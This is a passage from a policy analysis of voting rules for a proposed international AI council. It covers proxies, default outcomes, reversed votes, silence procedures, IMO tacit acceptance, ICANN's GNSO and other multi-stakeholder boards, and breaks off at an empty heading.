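Suppose the council's example vote, with three members absent, is on an order that needs two thirds of votes cast. Before the meeting, member A, which supports the order, obtains a discretionary proxy from one absent member, and member B, which opposes it, obtains proxies from the other two. One of the two members that gave B their proxies favours the order, but it signed its proxy two years ago.

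| Rule on proxies | Yes | No | Share voting yes | Result at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies | 7 | 3 | 70% | Passes |
| Unlimited discretionary proxies | 8 | 5 | 62% | Fails |
| At most one proxy for each holder | 8 | 4 | 67% | Passes |
| Unlimited proxies, but directed | 9 | 4 | 69% | Passes |
| Discretionary proxies that expire after a year | 8 | 4 | 67% | Passes |

Only directed proxies, which tell the holder how to vote, give the result that the absent members wanted. A cap on the number of proxies a member may hold reduces the holder's power, but it discards votes regardless of their owners' opinions. An expiry date removes a proxy that its owner may have forgotten, but the owner then has no vote unless it signs a new one. The holder of a directed proxy cannot respond to amendments unless the absent member authorises it to abstain if the text changes or gives it some discretion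 within written limits.

If each member present can hold up to c proxies, it can cast up to 1 + c votes, so casting eight of the council's 15 votes takes at least 8 ÷ (1 + c) members, rounded up. That is eight members without proxies, four with a cap of one proxy and three with a cap of two. Without a cap, one member holding seven proxies is enough. If absent members represented by proxy counted towards a quorum of eight, four members with one proxy each could hold a valid meeting. The council can avoid this by counting only members that attend in person or online, although opponents could still break the quorum by leaving.

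Proxies are most useful when the council counts yes votes as a share of all members, including those absent. With nine supporters who each attend 80 percent of the time, a proposal that needs an absolute majority passes in only 44 percent of cases. If each absent supporter had a reliable proxy half of the time, 90 percent of supporters would vote on average, and the proposal would pass in 77 percent of cases.

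### Vote trading and pressure on dependent states

Governments already offer favours for votes. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 percent while it was an elected member of the Council. The aid may have bought goodwill as well as specific votes. In 2010 undercover reporters from The Sunday Times found officials of several small states willing to discuss selling their votes in the International Whaling Commission. The next year the Commission required members to pay their dues from government accounts, so that nobody else could pay on their behalf.

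Discretionary proxies make such deals easier to enforce. A government that buys an ordinary vote has to trust the other state's delegate to attend and keep the bargain, but one that obtains a proxy can cast the vote itself. The buyer can also present the arrangement as help for a state that cannot afford to send a delegate. On an AI council, a country that depends on a large power for chips or cloud computing might find such an offer hard to refuse.

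A directed proxy stops the holder from changing the vote, but a powerful government can insist on seeing the instructions. An electronic ballot that the member can change until the deadline offers better protection against pressure, because nobody watching the first vote can be sure that it is final. Estonia allows voters to change their ballots in its internet elections for the same reason. This protection works only if the final vote is secret, but other governments and the public would want to know how a council member voted on an order to a developer.

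Vote trading is not always harmful. A small state that cares about access to AI for its hospitals may sensibly trade its vote on chip inspections for support on hospital access. But trades can harm members outside the deal. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) showed that a series of trades can leave every member worse off, even though each trade benefits the two members that make it.

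A proxy limited to one named proposal is harder to trade than one that covers a whole year, because the buyer has to negotiate again for each proposal. Publishing proxies also makes trading harder. The ITU issues a conference document about each proxy, so other delegations can see if one government is collecting them and approach the absent states before the vote.

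## What takes effect if no decision is reached

Proxies and remote ballots help a body reach a valid decision, but some votes will still fall short. The default outcome then takes effect. Absent members help a proposal's opponents if it fails without enough yes votes, and its supporters if it takes effect unless enough members vote no.

A default can take four forms. The proposal may fail, as it does under most of the rules described so far. In a reversed vote, it takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. A measure already in force may lapse unless members renew it, or an official may decide in the members' place.

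Suppose the 15-seat council votes on a pause in a training run and needs eight votes to depart from the default. As before, seven members favour the pause, three oppose it, two abstain and three are absent:

| Default outcome | Result | Whom absence helps |
|---|---|---|
| The pause fails unless eight vote for it | No pause | Opponents |
| The pause takes effect unless eight vote against it | Pause | Supporters |
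| An existing pause lapses unless eight vote to renew it | The pause ends | Opponents |
| The chief inspector decides if neither side has eight votes | Depends on the inspector | Whichever side the inspector agrees with |

A government negotiating the council's treaty may therefore gain more by shaping the default than by slightly raising or lowering the voting threshold.

### Two inspection rules

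Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state that it suspects of a violation. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the request goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The Director-General checks it, starts preparations and notifies the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. The Council's discussions must not delay the inspectors. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all Council members decide to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

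The Council has 41 members, so 31 must vote to stop an inspection. If 11 are absent, the remaining 30 cannot stop it. The requesting and inspected states may not take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council and still count towards the total, nine other absences are enough to prevent the Council from stopping the inspection.

The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has the opposite default. Preparations for an on-site inspection stop unless at least 30 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote yes within 96 hours of the request (CTBTO, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2022). The Council will have 51 members once the treaty is in force, so 30 votes are 59 percent if everyone attends. If 12 members are absent, 30 votes are 77 percent of the remaining 39.

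| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| If the council does nothing | Inspection goes ahead | Inspection does not take place |
| Votes needed to change this | 31 against | 30 in favour |
| Time allowed | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Absences that make the default certain | 11 | 22 |

Absences can change the outcome under both rules. Suppose the requesting and inspected states sit on the council but cannot vote, and every other member has an 80 percent chance of voting in time. If all 39 other members of the chemical weapons council consider a request abusive, they have only a 62 percent chance of stopping it. If 35 of the other 49 members of the test ban council want an inspection, they have only a 27 percent chance of reaching the required 30 votes.

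The chemical weapons rule allows some pointless inspections so that a suspected state's friends cannot easily prevent a justified one. The test ban rule gives more weight to the risk of abuse. An earlier draft of the test ban treaty required only a simple majority of the council, but China wanted a higher threshold, and negotiators raised it to 30 votes in the last weeks of the talks. To discourage abusive requests, each treaty's council can consider charging the requesting state for the costs. The test ban council can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

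Once an inspection under the test ban treaty has begun, the default changes to continuing it. The inspectors must report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless 26 council members, a majority of the full council, vote within 72 hours to stop it. But the inspectors need 26 yes votes to drill or to stay longer than 60 days. If they recommend ending the inspection early, it ends unless 34 members, two thirds of the full council, vote against ending it. If 26 members were absent, the council could neither stop the inspection nor allow drilling.

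No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. The test ban treaty's inspection rule is also unused, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 states on a list must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

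A favourable default is therefore not enough to make governments use an inspection right. A state that requests a challenge inspection must openly accuse another government, may have to reveal what its intelligence services know, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. An AI council could lower this barrier by letting its own inspectors start inspections.

### Reversed votes in trade, mining and public finance

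The WTO adopts dispute rulings by default to stop governments from blocking rulings against themselves. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's report took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could veto it. Now the Dispute Settlement Body adopts a panel report within 60 days of its circulation, unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. The winning government would have to join that consensus, which it has no reason to do. Members have never rejected a report this way.

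Reversed consensus also changes who has to attend. Under the WTO's ordinary consensus rule, the losing party would have to be present to block a report. The reversed rule instead requires the presence of at least one member willing to object to the report's rejection, because consensus still includes only the members at the meeting. If the winner were absent, the others could in theory agree to reject the report, but an objection from any one of them would prevent this.

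The WTO also uses reversed consensus to set up panels and to authorise retaliation against governments that ignore rulings. It does not use this rule to appoint Appellate Body members, so the United States could keep those seats empty. A reversed vote on appointments would need someone to choose the candidates, and governments have been unwilling to give up that choice.

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. A company or state that wants to explore or mine there submits a plan of work, which a commission of experts reviews. If the commission recommends approval, the Authority's 36-state Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers (groups of states with similar interests). If the Council takes no decision within the time limit, normally 60 days,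 the plan counts as approved.

Forethought lists the same combination, two thirds and a majority of each chamber, as the Council's rule for decisions of substance. When the rule applies to a rejection, it protects the applicant. Three of the chambers have only four members each, so if all four vote and two support a mining plan, that chamber has no majority against it and the plan can't be rejected, even if the other 34 of the Council's 36 members oppose it.

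The Authority has another default that is much less clear. If a state asks it to finish its mining regulations and it fails to do so within two years, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" applications without them. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. Governments disagreed about whether the Council had to approve an application or could reject it after considering it, because the treaty leaves this open.

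The EU reversed its voting rule for fines after its finance ministers had protected each other. In November 2003 the Commission recommended further steps against France and Germany over their budget deficits, but too few governments voted in favour. Under a 2011 regulation, if the Commission recommends fining a euro country for failing to correct a deficit, the fine takes effect unless the Council rejects it by qualified majority within ten days. Only euro countries vote, and the country concerned does not.

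There are 21 euro countries, so 20 can vote on a fine against one of them. Under the reversed rule, rejecting the fine takes at least 11 countries with at least 65 percent of the 20 countries' combined population. If eight governments support a fine, five oppose it and seven say nothing, the country would have to pay under this rule but not under an ordinary qualified majority.

The reversed rule moved the political pressure from the Council to the Commission, which was still unwilling to fine any member state. In July 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, so the Commission had to recommend a penalty. It recommended fines of zero, and the ministers accepted them.

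A reversed vote gives more power to whoever can make proposals. The WTO, the Seabed Authority and the EU limit this power by leaving proposals to a panel, an expert commission and the European Commission, respectively. If any member of the 15-seat council could propose an order that took effect unless eight members voted against it, one member could pass an order whenever seven others were absent, even if the remaining seven all opposed it. The council should probably let only its inspectors make such proposals, or require several members to sponsor them.

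### Silence procedures

A silence procedure is a way to make a consensus decision in writing. Someone circulates a text with a deadline, and the text takes effect unless a member objects ("breaks silence") before then. International organisations often use it for routine business because members don't have to meet.

The UN General Assembly adopted a silence procedure in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic prevented it from meeting. Its president could circulate a draft for at least 72 hours, during which any of the 193 members could veto it by objecting. In April, a Russian draft declaration on the pandemic failed because several governments, including the United States and Ukraine, objected. In an ordinary vote, the draft would have passed with more yes votes than no votes.

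A government can use that veto only if it objects before the deadline. If a member misses one deadline in five, a proposal that it alone opposes will pass 20 percent of the time. With two such opponents, each missing deadlines independently, the proposal will pass 4 percent of the time. A large ministry with staff on call will rarely miss a deadline, so the risk falls mostly on small delegations.

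Members can sometimes bypass an objection by moving the decision to a body where an objector has no seat. In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, France and Belgium objected under NATO's silence procedure to a plan to prepare the defence of Turkey, and Germany supported them. NATO moved the decision to its Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and approved the preparations there within a week.

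An AI council could use a silence procedure for routine matters such as inspection schedules. It is a poor choice for an order against a developer, because the developer's home government could block the order with one email, without having to explain its objection at a meeting.

### Measures that lapse and officials who decide

A time limit makes a measure easier to accept, because opponents know it will end unless enough members vote to renew it. But each renewal vote gives opponents another chance to block the measure. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to extend UN aid deliveries from Turkey into north-western Syria. The authorisation lapsed, although 13 of the 15 members had voted to continue it.

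Absences matter more when a measure must be renewed several times. With nine supporters, six opponents and 80 percent attendance, as in the earlier examples, a pause that needs eight yes votes at each renewal is renewed three times in a row only 8 percent of the time. If a simple majority of votes cast is enough, the figure is about 70 percent. Draft AI treaties with 30-day emergency measures would face this problem if the danger lasted longer than a month.

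The Security Council's 2015 resolution on the Iranian nuclear agreement also used a time limit, but with the opposite default. If a party to the agreement complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four yes votes in September, and the sanctions returned later that month. Russia and China denied that the procedure had been valid, so members still disagreed about whether the sanctions were legally in force.

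An official can also break a deadlock. If the parties to a WTO dispute cannot agree on the panel's members within 20 days, either party can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them, so neither can stop the case by rejecting every candidate.

If an AI council failed to reach a decision, an official could act quickly. A chief inspector, for example, could order a pause of a few days while the members assembled. But members that trust the official would have less reason to attend, and governments would fight harder over who got the job. The rules should also name a deputy. Otherwise a government could stop this default from working by keeping the post empty, as happened with the Appellate Body.

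### Tacit acceptance of shipping rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, treats silence as acceptance when it amends its technical conventions. Under the older procedure, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, such as two thirds, had accepted it. According to the IMO, this led to long delays because most governments had no urgent reason to complete the paperwork. Under the newer procedure, called tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object beforehand.

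Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, a committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties that vote. *Article 16 Amendments*, on acts.co.za, gives the parties at least ten months to object. The amendment fails only if a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later, except for parties that have declared that they do not accept it.

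Most amendments attract little opposition. For example, when the committee amended an appendix on ships' garbage, nobody objected by the February 2005 deadline, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*. The change took effect that August.

The committee can instead choose explicit acceptance. An amendment then takes effect only if two thirds of the parties accept it and those parties together have at least half of the world's tonnage. Suppose 20 of 108 parties accept an amendment, ten object and 78 never reply, and the objectors have little tonnage. The amendment takes effect under tacit acceptance, because 36 parties would have to object to stop it, but it does not take effect under explicit acceptance, because 72 parties would have to accept it.

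### The dispute over shipping emissions

This choice became central to a dispute over the IMO's net-zero framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships. Ships that missed targets for cleaner fuel would have to pay into a fund. The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions and the United States absent. The committee called an extraordinary session for October to adopt the framework formally.

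By then the United States had begun campaigning against the plan. It threatened tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework*. At the October session, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance, as Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports.

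The proposal to require explicit acceptance could have stopped the framework without changing its emissions rules. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by an association of shipowners, explains that the draft contained fixed dates based on the 16-month tacit procedure. Under explicit acceptance, the framework might have taken effect much later or never, and some of its requirements could already have been out of date by then. Many states supported the proposal, while others insisted on tacit acceptance, the IMO's usual practice for some 50 years.

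The committee came close to voting on the acceptance procedure but never did, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. CIMAC, an association of engine makers, reports in *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025) that the vote on the motion was 57 in favour and 49 against, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. Greece and Cyprus abstained, although they had supported the framework in April.

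The motion passed with 54 percent of the votes cast, but only 45 percent of the 127 delegations that voted or abstained supported it. If abstentions had counted toward the total, the motion would have needed 64 votes and failed. Nobody knows how the eight absent delegations would have voted, but if all eight had voted against the motion, the vote would have been tied.

An adjournment was easier to win than an argument about the framework because it needed only a simple majority, and a government under American pressure could support it without voting against climate action. In the meantime, ships by default paid nothing for their emissions. The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial amendments that the committee had bundled with the framework, including one on an emission control area in the north-east Atlantic.

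In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). At the committee's next regular session, which ended on 1 May, the two camps were of similar size and delegates chose not to force a vote (Schuler, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, 2026). They planned further talks and scheduled the adjourned session for 4 December, subject to confirmation (MarineLink, *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework*, 2026).

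The adoption vote did not take place in December either. On 30 November the IMO extended the committee's regular meeting to include 4 December, the day reserved for the adjourned session. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that talks the week before had ended without an agreed text.

The committee instead approved a weaker compromise as a basis for negotiation. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the compromise would replace two sets of targets with one, at least at first, and might let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. The measures cannot start before 2029, and talks resume in April 2027. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that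 countries may weaken the plan to reach consensus.

Tacit acceptance never applied, because it covers only amendments that the committee has adopted. A default that favours action after adoption does not help supporters if opponents can keep postponing the adoption vote. An AI council with a reversed vote would need a rule that an adjournment does not extend the deadline.

### Whether silence is consent

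Under tacit acceptance, which Abashidze examines in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, an amendment binds every state that does not explicitly reject it in time. This looks suspicious because a treaty traditionally binds only states that have agreed to it. A ministry may stay silent because it supports the amendment or because it has no lawyer to read it. The government may also acquire new duties without asking its parliament.

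One reply is that states agreed to this procedure when they joined the convention. That is convincing for a change governments could have expected, such as one to the rules on ships' garbage, but less so for the net-zero framework, which would have collected large sums under a convention about pollution standards. The IMO's lawyers advised that the convention allowed this, according to BIMCO, but several member states thought it went beyond the convention's scope.

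A state can also protect itself by opting out. Amendments to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. The United States rejected a set of amendments in July 2025, and they took effect for most other countries that September. But an opt-out would make little sense for an order to pause a training run, because the developer's home government is the one most likely to opt out and the only one that can enforce the order.

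The best reply to the objection about consent is that silence has an effect under every default. If an amendment needs 72 acceptances, 37 governments that never answer can block it for all the others, who have not consented to that either. The default should therefore depend on which mistake would do more harm. A short pause that most members did not want costs a developer money, but the council can lift it. A failure to pause may be impossible to correct if a model escapes or somebody steals its weights. A permanent ban on a model is harder to undo than a pause, so it should require votes in favor.

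The council could also make silence more informative by requiring a minimum number of members to confirm receipt of a proposal before the deadline starts to run. A member that confirms and then says nothing has at least had the chance to object. But opponents could delay an urgent order by refusing to confirm, so the rule would need an exception for messages that can be shown to have reached a member's duty officer.

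### Counting an absence as part of a no vote

A voting rule can treat a member's silence as something between full consent and full refusal. In *Safe Voting*, Meir, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon study rules that add virtual votes for the status quo when some voters do not take part. They wrote mainly about online communities, which also face fake accounts, but the method applies to a council with absent members. They describe a trade-off between safety (a minority cannot impose a change that most people oppose) and liveness (those who vote can still change something).

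In a simple version for a council, each absent member adds a fixed number of virtual no votes, w. A proposal passes if Y > N + w × B, where Y and N are again the yes and no votes and B is the number of absent members. If w is zero, this is a simple majority. If w is one and nobody abstains, it is an absolute majority. The table shows what happens in between:

| Votes in the 15-seat council | w = 0 | w = ½ | w = 1 |
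|---|---|---|---|
| 7 yes, 3 no, 2 abstain, 3 absent | Passes, 7 to 3 | Passes, 7 to 4.5 | Passes, 7 to 6 |
| 8 yes, 1 no, 6 absent | Passes, 8 to 1 | Passes, 8 to 4 | Passes, 8 to 7 |
| 6 yes, 3 no, 6 absent | Passes, 6 to 3 | Fails, 6 to 6 | Fails, 6 to 9 |
| 4 yes, 1 no, 10 absent | Passes, 4 to 1 | Fails, 4 to 6 | Fails, 4 to 11 |

Counting each absence as half a vote against a proposal protects the council as long as the absent members would not have opposed it by more than three to one. If four absent members would have voted three to one against, their votes would have added a net two to the opposition, the same number the rule adds.

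The drawback is that more proposals fail. With the same nine supporters, six opponents and 80 percent attendance, a proposal passes 66 percent of the time if w is one half, which is about midway between the pass rates under simple and absolute majority. The earlier combination of a simple majority with at least six yes votes passes both popular and unpopular proposals more often. If all six opponents boycott, the two rules give the same result.

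Fractional votes give opponents a reason to attend, because a no vote counts twice as much as an absence. But a member that attends and abstains leaves the no side with half a vote less than if it had stayed away, so a government with mild doubts would do better not to attend. The council could avoid this by counting each abstention as half a no vote too. The example vote would still pass, by 7 to 5.5.

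Virtual votes for the status quo would often favour AI developers. If a training run is under way, the status quo is that it continues, so every absence would count partly against a pause. A council that feared irreversible harm more than delay could instead cast the virtual votes for a temporary pause, which would give developers a reason to get their governments to attend.

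## Bodies with separate member groups, and members who must sit out

Most of the rules described so far combine members' votes into a single total. A body that seats governments, companies and civil society may instead count each group's votes separately and require enough yes votes from every group. With a single total, two groups could regularly outvote the third, which would then have little reason to stay. Separate counts also show whether the members that must carry out a decision support it.

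Suppose the 15-seat council gives five seats to each of the three groups. If all votes are counted together, eight yes votes are enough, so governments and companies could adopt a proposal that every civil society member opposed. If a proposal instead needs three of the five votes in each group, it can fail with 12 members in favour if only two of them are from civil society. Under this rule, the council can adopt nothing when three members of one group are absent, even if everyone else attends, because that group has only two votes left.

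### ICANN's two houses

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. Its Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy for generic domains such as .com. The GNSO's council has 20 voting members in two houses, which contain four stakeholder groups:

| House | Members | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted Parties House | Three from registries, which run the domains; three from registrars, which sell names in them; one appointee of a nominating committee | 7 |
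| Non-Contracted Parties House | Six from commercial interests; six from noncommercial users; one appointee of the nominating committee | 13 |

Version 3.7 of the GNSO's *Operating Procedures*, from September 2024, was still in force according to a June 2026 copy of the GNSO's list of current documents. A September draft revision (GNSO, 2026) keeps the voting rules described here.

Under the procedures, an ordinary motion needs yes votes from more than half of the seats in each house, or at least four of seven in one and seven of 13 in the other. These thresholds don't change with attendance, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a no vote. The minimum of 11 yes votes equals a majority of all 20 seats, but the motion must meet the threshold in both houses. A motion with 16 supporters fails if only three of them sit in the smaller house.

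In May 2026 the GNSO council voted to update two of its manuals. In the smaller house, five members voted yes and two were absent. In the larger house, ten voted yes, two voted no and one was absent. The vote record counts absent members in the total, so it gives support as 71 percent in the smaller house and 77 percent in the larger one (GNSO, 2026). If two of the five supporters in the smaller house had abstained, the motion would have failed there with three votes of seven, although nobody in that house voted against it.

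Lower thresholds can stop one house from blocking everything. According to a table by the GNSO (2011), the council could start policy work within its remit with three votes in the smaller house and five in the larger. Five votes in the smaller house alone, or nine in the larger alone, were also enough. Approving a policy took at least four votes in the smaller house and seven in the larger. The council could therefore study a question that one house wanted to avoid, but it needed votes from both houses to adopt a policy.

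The quorum is a majority of the members in each house, including at least one member of each stakeholder group. This rule prevents the council from deciding while a whole group is missing, but it also lets a group stop a vote by staying away. Suppose the three registrars oppose an ordinary motion and the other 17 members support it. If the registrars attend and vote no, the motion passes with four of seven votes in their house. If all three stay away, the council has no quorum, although 17 of its 20 members are present.

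### Remedies for a missing vote

Counting by house also makes ordinary absences more likely to defeat a motion. Suppose five of the seven members in one house and nine of the 13 in the other favour a motion, and each member attends 80 percent of the time. Leaving the quorum aside, the motion passes 54 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if any 11 of the 20 votes were enough. If each absent supporter had a reliable proxy half the time, the motion would pass 87 percent of the time even when counted by house.

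The GNSO's procedures offer four remedies:

| Remedy | When a councillor can use it | How it works | Effect on the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absentee ballot | Absence from one of four types of vote | The councillor votes after the meeting | None |
| Voting direction | A likely abstention | The organisation that appointed the councillor instructs them to vote yes or no | None |
| Proxy | Absence or abstention | Another councillor casts the vote | An absent councillor does not count |
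| Temporary alternate | Long absence, vacancy or abstention | A substitute from the appointing organisation sits and votes | A substitute who attends counts |

Absent councillors can vote by absentee ballot on starting policy work, approving its recommendations, changing the rules and filling council seats. They normally have 72 hours after the meeting ends to vote, but the chair can shorten this to 24 hours or extend it to seven days if the vice-chairs present agree. An absent councillor may therefore know how everyone else voted, and can decide the result if a motion is one vote short.

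A proxy holder must follow the instructions of the organisation that appointed the absent councillor or, if it gave none, the councillor's own instructions. If neither gave instructions, the holder votes according to conscience. Nobody may hold more than one proxy. A councillor can also give a proxy during a meeting before leaving, and the latest notice overrides earlier ones.

If a councillor misses two regular meetings in a row without notice, the secretariat tells the appointing organisation, which may name a temporary alternate. This rule does not help against a boycott by a stakeholder group, because the group will not send an alternate.

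### The argument over abstentions

The council did not always use a fixed denominator. A text from the GNSO (2008) required a majority of the members present. In September 2009, while the council was preparing rules for the two houses, its members argued by email about what effect an abstention should have.

Sheppard (2009), in *Abstentions*, wrote that all other international organisations, as standard practice, do not count abstentions as votes, and he quoted rule 86 of the UN General Assembly. This is not true of the Council of the European Union, where an abstention counts against most proposals. Doria (2009), in *Abstentions*, replied that the real choice was between a majority of a house's members and a majority of votes cast. She quoted Robert's Rules of Order, an American manual of meeting procedure, which she thought allowed either.

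Doria's question was the right one, because the two sides could agree on what "abstain" meant and still disagree about whether a motion had passed. She also pointed out that ICANN's newly approved bylaws required a majority of each house, while one passage in the council's procedures referred to votes cast. She thought the council would have to ask ICANN's board to change the bylaws if it kept that passage.

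The fixed denominator was adopted. A May 2010 draft (GNSO, 2010) already contained the present rule and acknowledged that an abstention would count as a no, but its remedies were more rigid. In most cases, a proxy could be used only if the appointing organisation had a position on the motion, and the proxy holder had to follow it. The GNSO (2011) proposed a simpler sequence, in which a councillor without voting instructions could turn to a proxy.

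The flexibility is useful because organisations cannot always agree on a position in time. At an extraordinary meeting in June 2026, a registrar on the council said his group had no official position because of the short deadline, according to minutes of the GNSO (2026). The vote record of the GNSO (2026) nevertheless shows all 20 votes cast, including those of absent councillors who had given proxies to colleagues in their own groups. All 20 were against the motion, so the proxies did not change the result, but they did put the absent councillors' opposition on record.

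### Silence in the Empowered Community

The June motion concerned the Empowered Community, a legal body through which ICANN's member groups can overrule its board on certain matters. It has five participants: the GNSO, its counterparts for country-code domains and internet addresses, a committee for individual internet users, and a committee of governments. Each participant decides its position internally and counts once.

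Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, the participants have 21 days after a public forum to support a petition, object to it or abstain. A participant that does not answer by the deadline counts as abstaining, even if it sends an answer later. A decision must have enough supporters and no more than one objector:

| Decision | Supporters needed | Objectors allowed | If nobody answers |
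|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 | 1 | The change fails |
| Reject a change to a standard bylaw | 3 | 1 | The change takes effect |
| Reject a budget | 4 | 1 | The budget stands |

A silent participant makes a decision harder to reach, but less so than an objector does. If three of the five participants support a change to a fundamental bylaw, it passes unless the other two both object. If three are silent, the change cannot pass, because only two are left to support it.

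For budgets, the limit on objections has no effect. Once four of the five participants support a rejection, only one is left to object.

ICANN's board can change a standard bylaw unless the participants stop it, but it can change a fundamental bylaw only if they approve. Fundamental bylaws cover matters such as ICANN's mission and how it chooses its directors, so it makes sense that the board cannot change them just because nobody replied.

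The participants used both procedures in the summer of 2026. The committee for individual users petitioned against a change to a standard bylaw on the timing of ICANN's reviews. The petition needed a second participant's support within seven days to proceed. The GNSO voted against supporting it at the June meeting, where its chair, Susan Payne, remarked on how little time the council had to respond. The country-code organisation announced after a special meeting that it would not support the petition either (ccNSO, 2026). AFRINIC's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* reports that the regional address registries had asked their communities for views and received none in support. The petition lapsed on 9 June, according to btw.media's *The empowered community that is not a member*, and the board's change stood.

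At this early stage, silence has the same effect as refusal because the petition needs an active supporter. A week is short for an organisation that must first consult its members. A body that uses group votes should base the deadline on how long the groups need to form a position, or let their representatives give provisional support.

The participants also considered changes to two fundamental bylaws. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) lists four of the five participants as having approved the changes. The committee of governments is not on the list, and the notice gives no reason. The changes needed only three supporters, but both would have failed if the rule had required all five.

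One of the changes allowed alternates on a committee that monitors how ICANN's domain-name records are run. Alejandra Reynoso of the country-code organisation explained at a forum, transcribed in ICANN (2026), that the committee has four members and needs all four for a quorum. If each member independently attends 90 percent of meetings, all four are present only 66 percent of the time. If each also has an equally reliable alternate, all four seats are filled 96 percent of the time. Another participant, Lori Schulman, asked whether alternates might rotate too often. Reynoso said they would join the calls and stay informed so they could step in when needed.

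No close vote on bylaws has tested the Empowered Community's thresholds. According to ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025), a discussion draft, the participants had never rejected a change to a standard bylaw or voted against a change to a fundamental one since the process began in 2016.

### Chambers and constituencies elsewhere

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies responsibly managed forests, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. A motion at its general assembly needs a majority in each chamber. Within each chamber, the global North and the global South each hold half of the voting weight, however many members they have.

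Giving each region the same total weight protects a region with few members. If a chamber has 120 northern and 40 southern members, each southern vote counts three times as much as a northern one. The effect of absences depends on whether the body bases the weights on membership or on turnout. Suppose all the northern members vote but only ten southern members do. Weights based on membership give those ten 20 percent of the weighted vote. Weights based on turnout give them half, so each of their votes counts 12 times as much as a northern one. Using turnout keeps the regions equal but can give a few people a great deal of power.

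The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which sets standards for disclosing oil, gas and mining revenues, has a 20-member board made up of a chair, eight members from countries, six from companies and investors, and five from civil society. The board tries to reach consensus. If it votes, a decision needs 13 yes votes, including at least a third of each group, which means three country members, two company members and two civil society members. Civil society can therefore block a decision only if four of its five members withhold their support. If the rule required a majority of each group, three would be enough.

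The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has two voting groups of ten members each. One consists of donor governments, companies and foundations, and the other of developing countries, non-governmental organisations and affected communities. If consensus fails, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present in each group. The quorum is a majority of each group.

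| Body | Votes needed in each group | When a group has too few members present |
|---|---|---|
| GNSO council | More than half of all seats in each house | No vote if a stakeholder group or a majority of a house is missing |
| FSC general assembly | A majority in each chamber | Weighting gives North and South equal shares within a chamber |
| EITI board | A third, plus 13 votes in total | A decision fails if the members present cannot supply the third |
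| Global Fund board | Two thirds of those present | No vote unless a majority of each group attends |

The Global Fund's quorum gives opponents less reason to boycott than the GNSO's. When all 20 members attend, four no votes in one group can defeat a proposal, but breaking the quorum takes five absences. On the GNSO council, three registrars can break the quorum but cannot defeat an ordinary motion by themselves. A body with a group quorum should ensure that breaking the quorum takes at least as many members as defeating a proposal.

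Of the three minimums for groups, EITI's probably suits frequent decisions best. It stops two groups from acting without real support from the third, but a few absences do not usually block the board. The FSC's requirement gives each chamber more protection, which is easier to justify for an assembly that meets every few years to set general policy.

### Who must sit out

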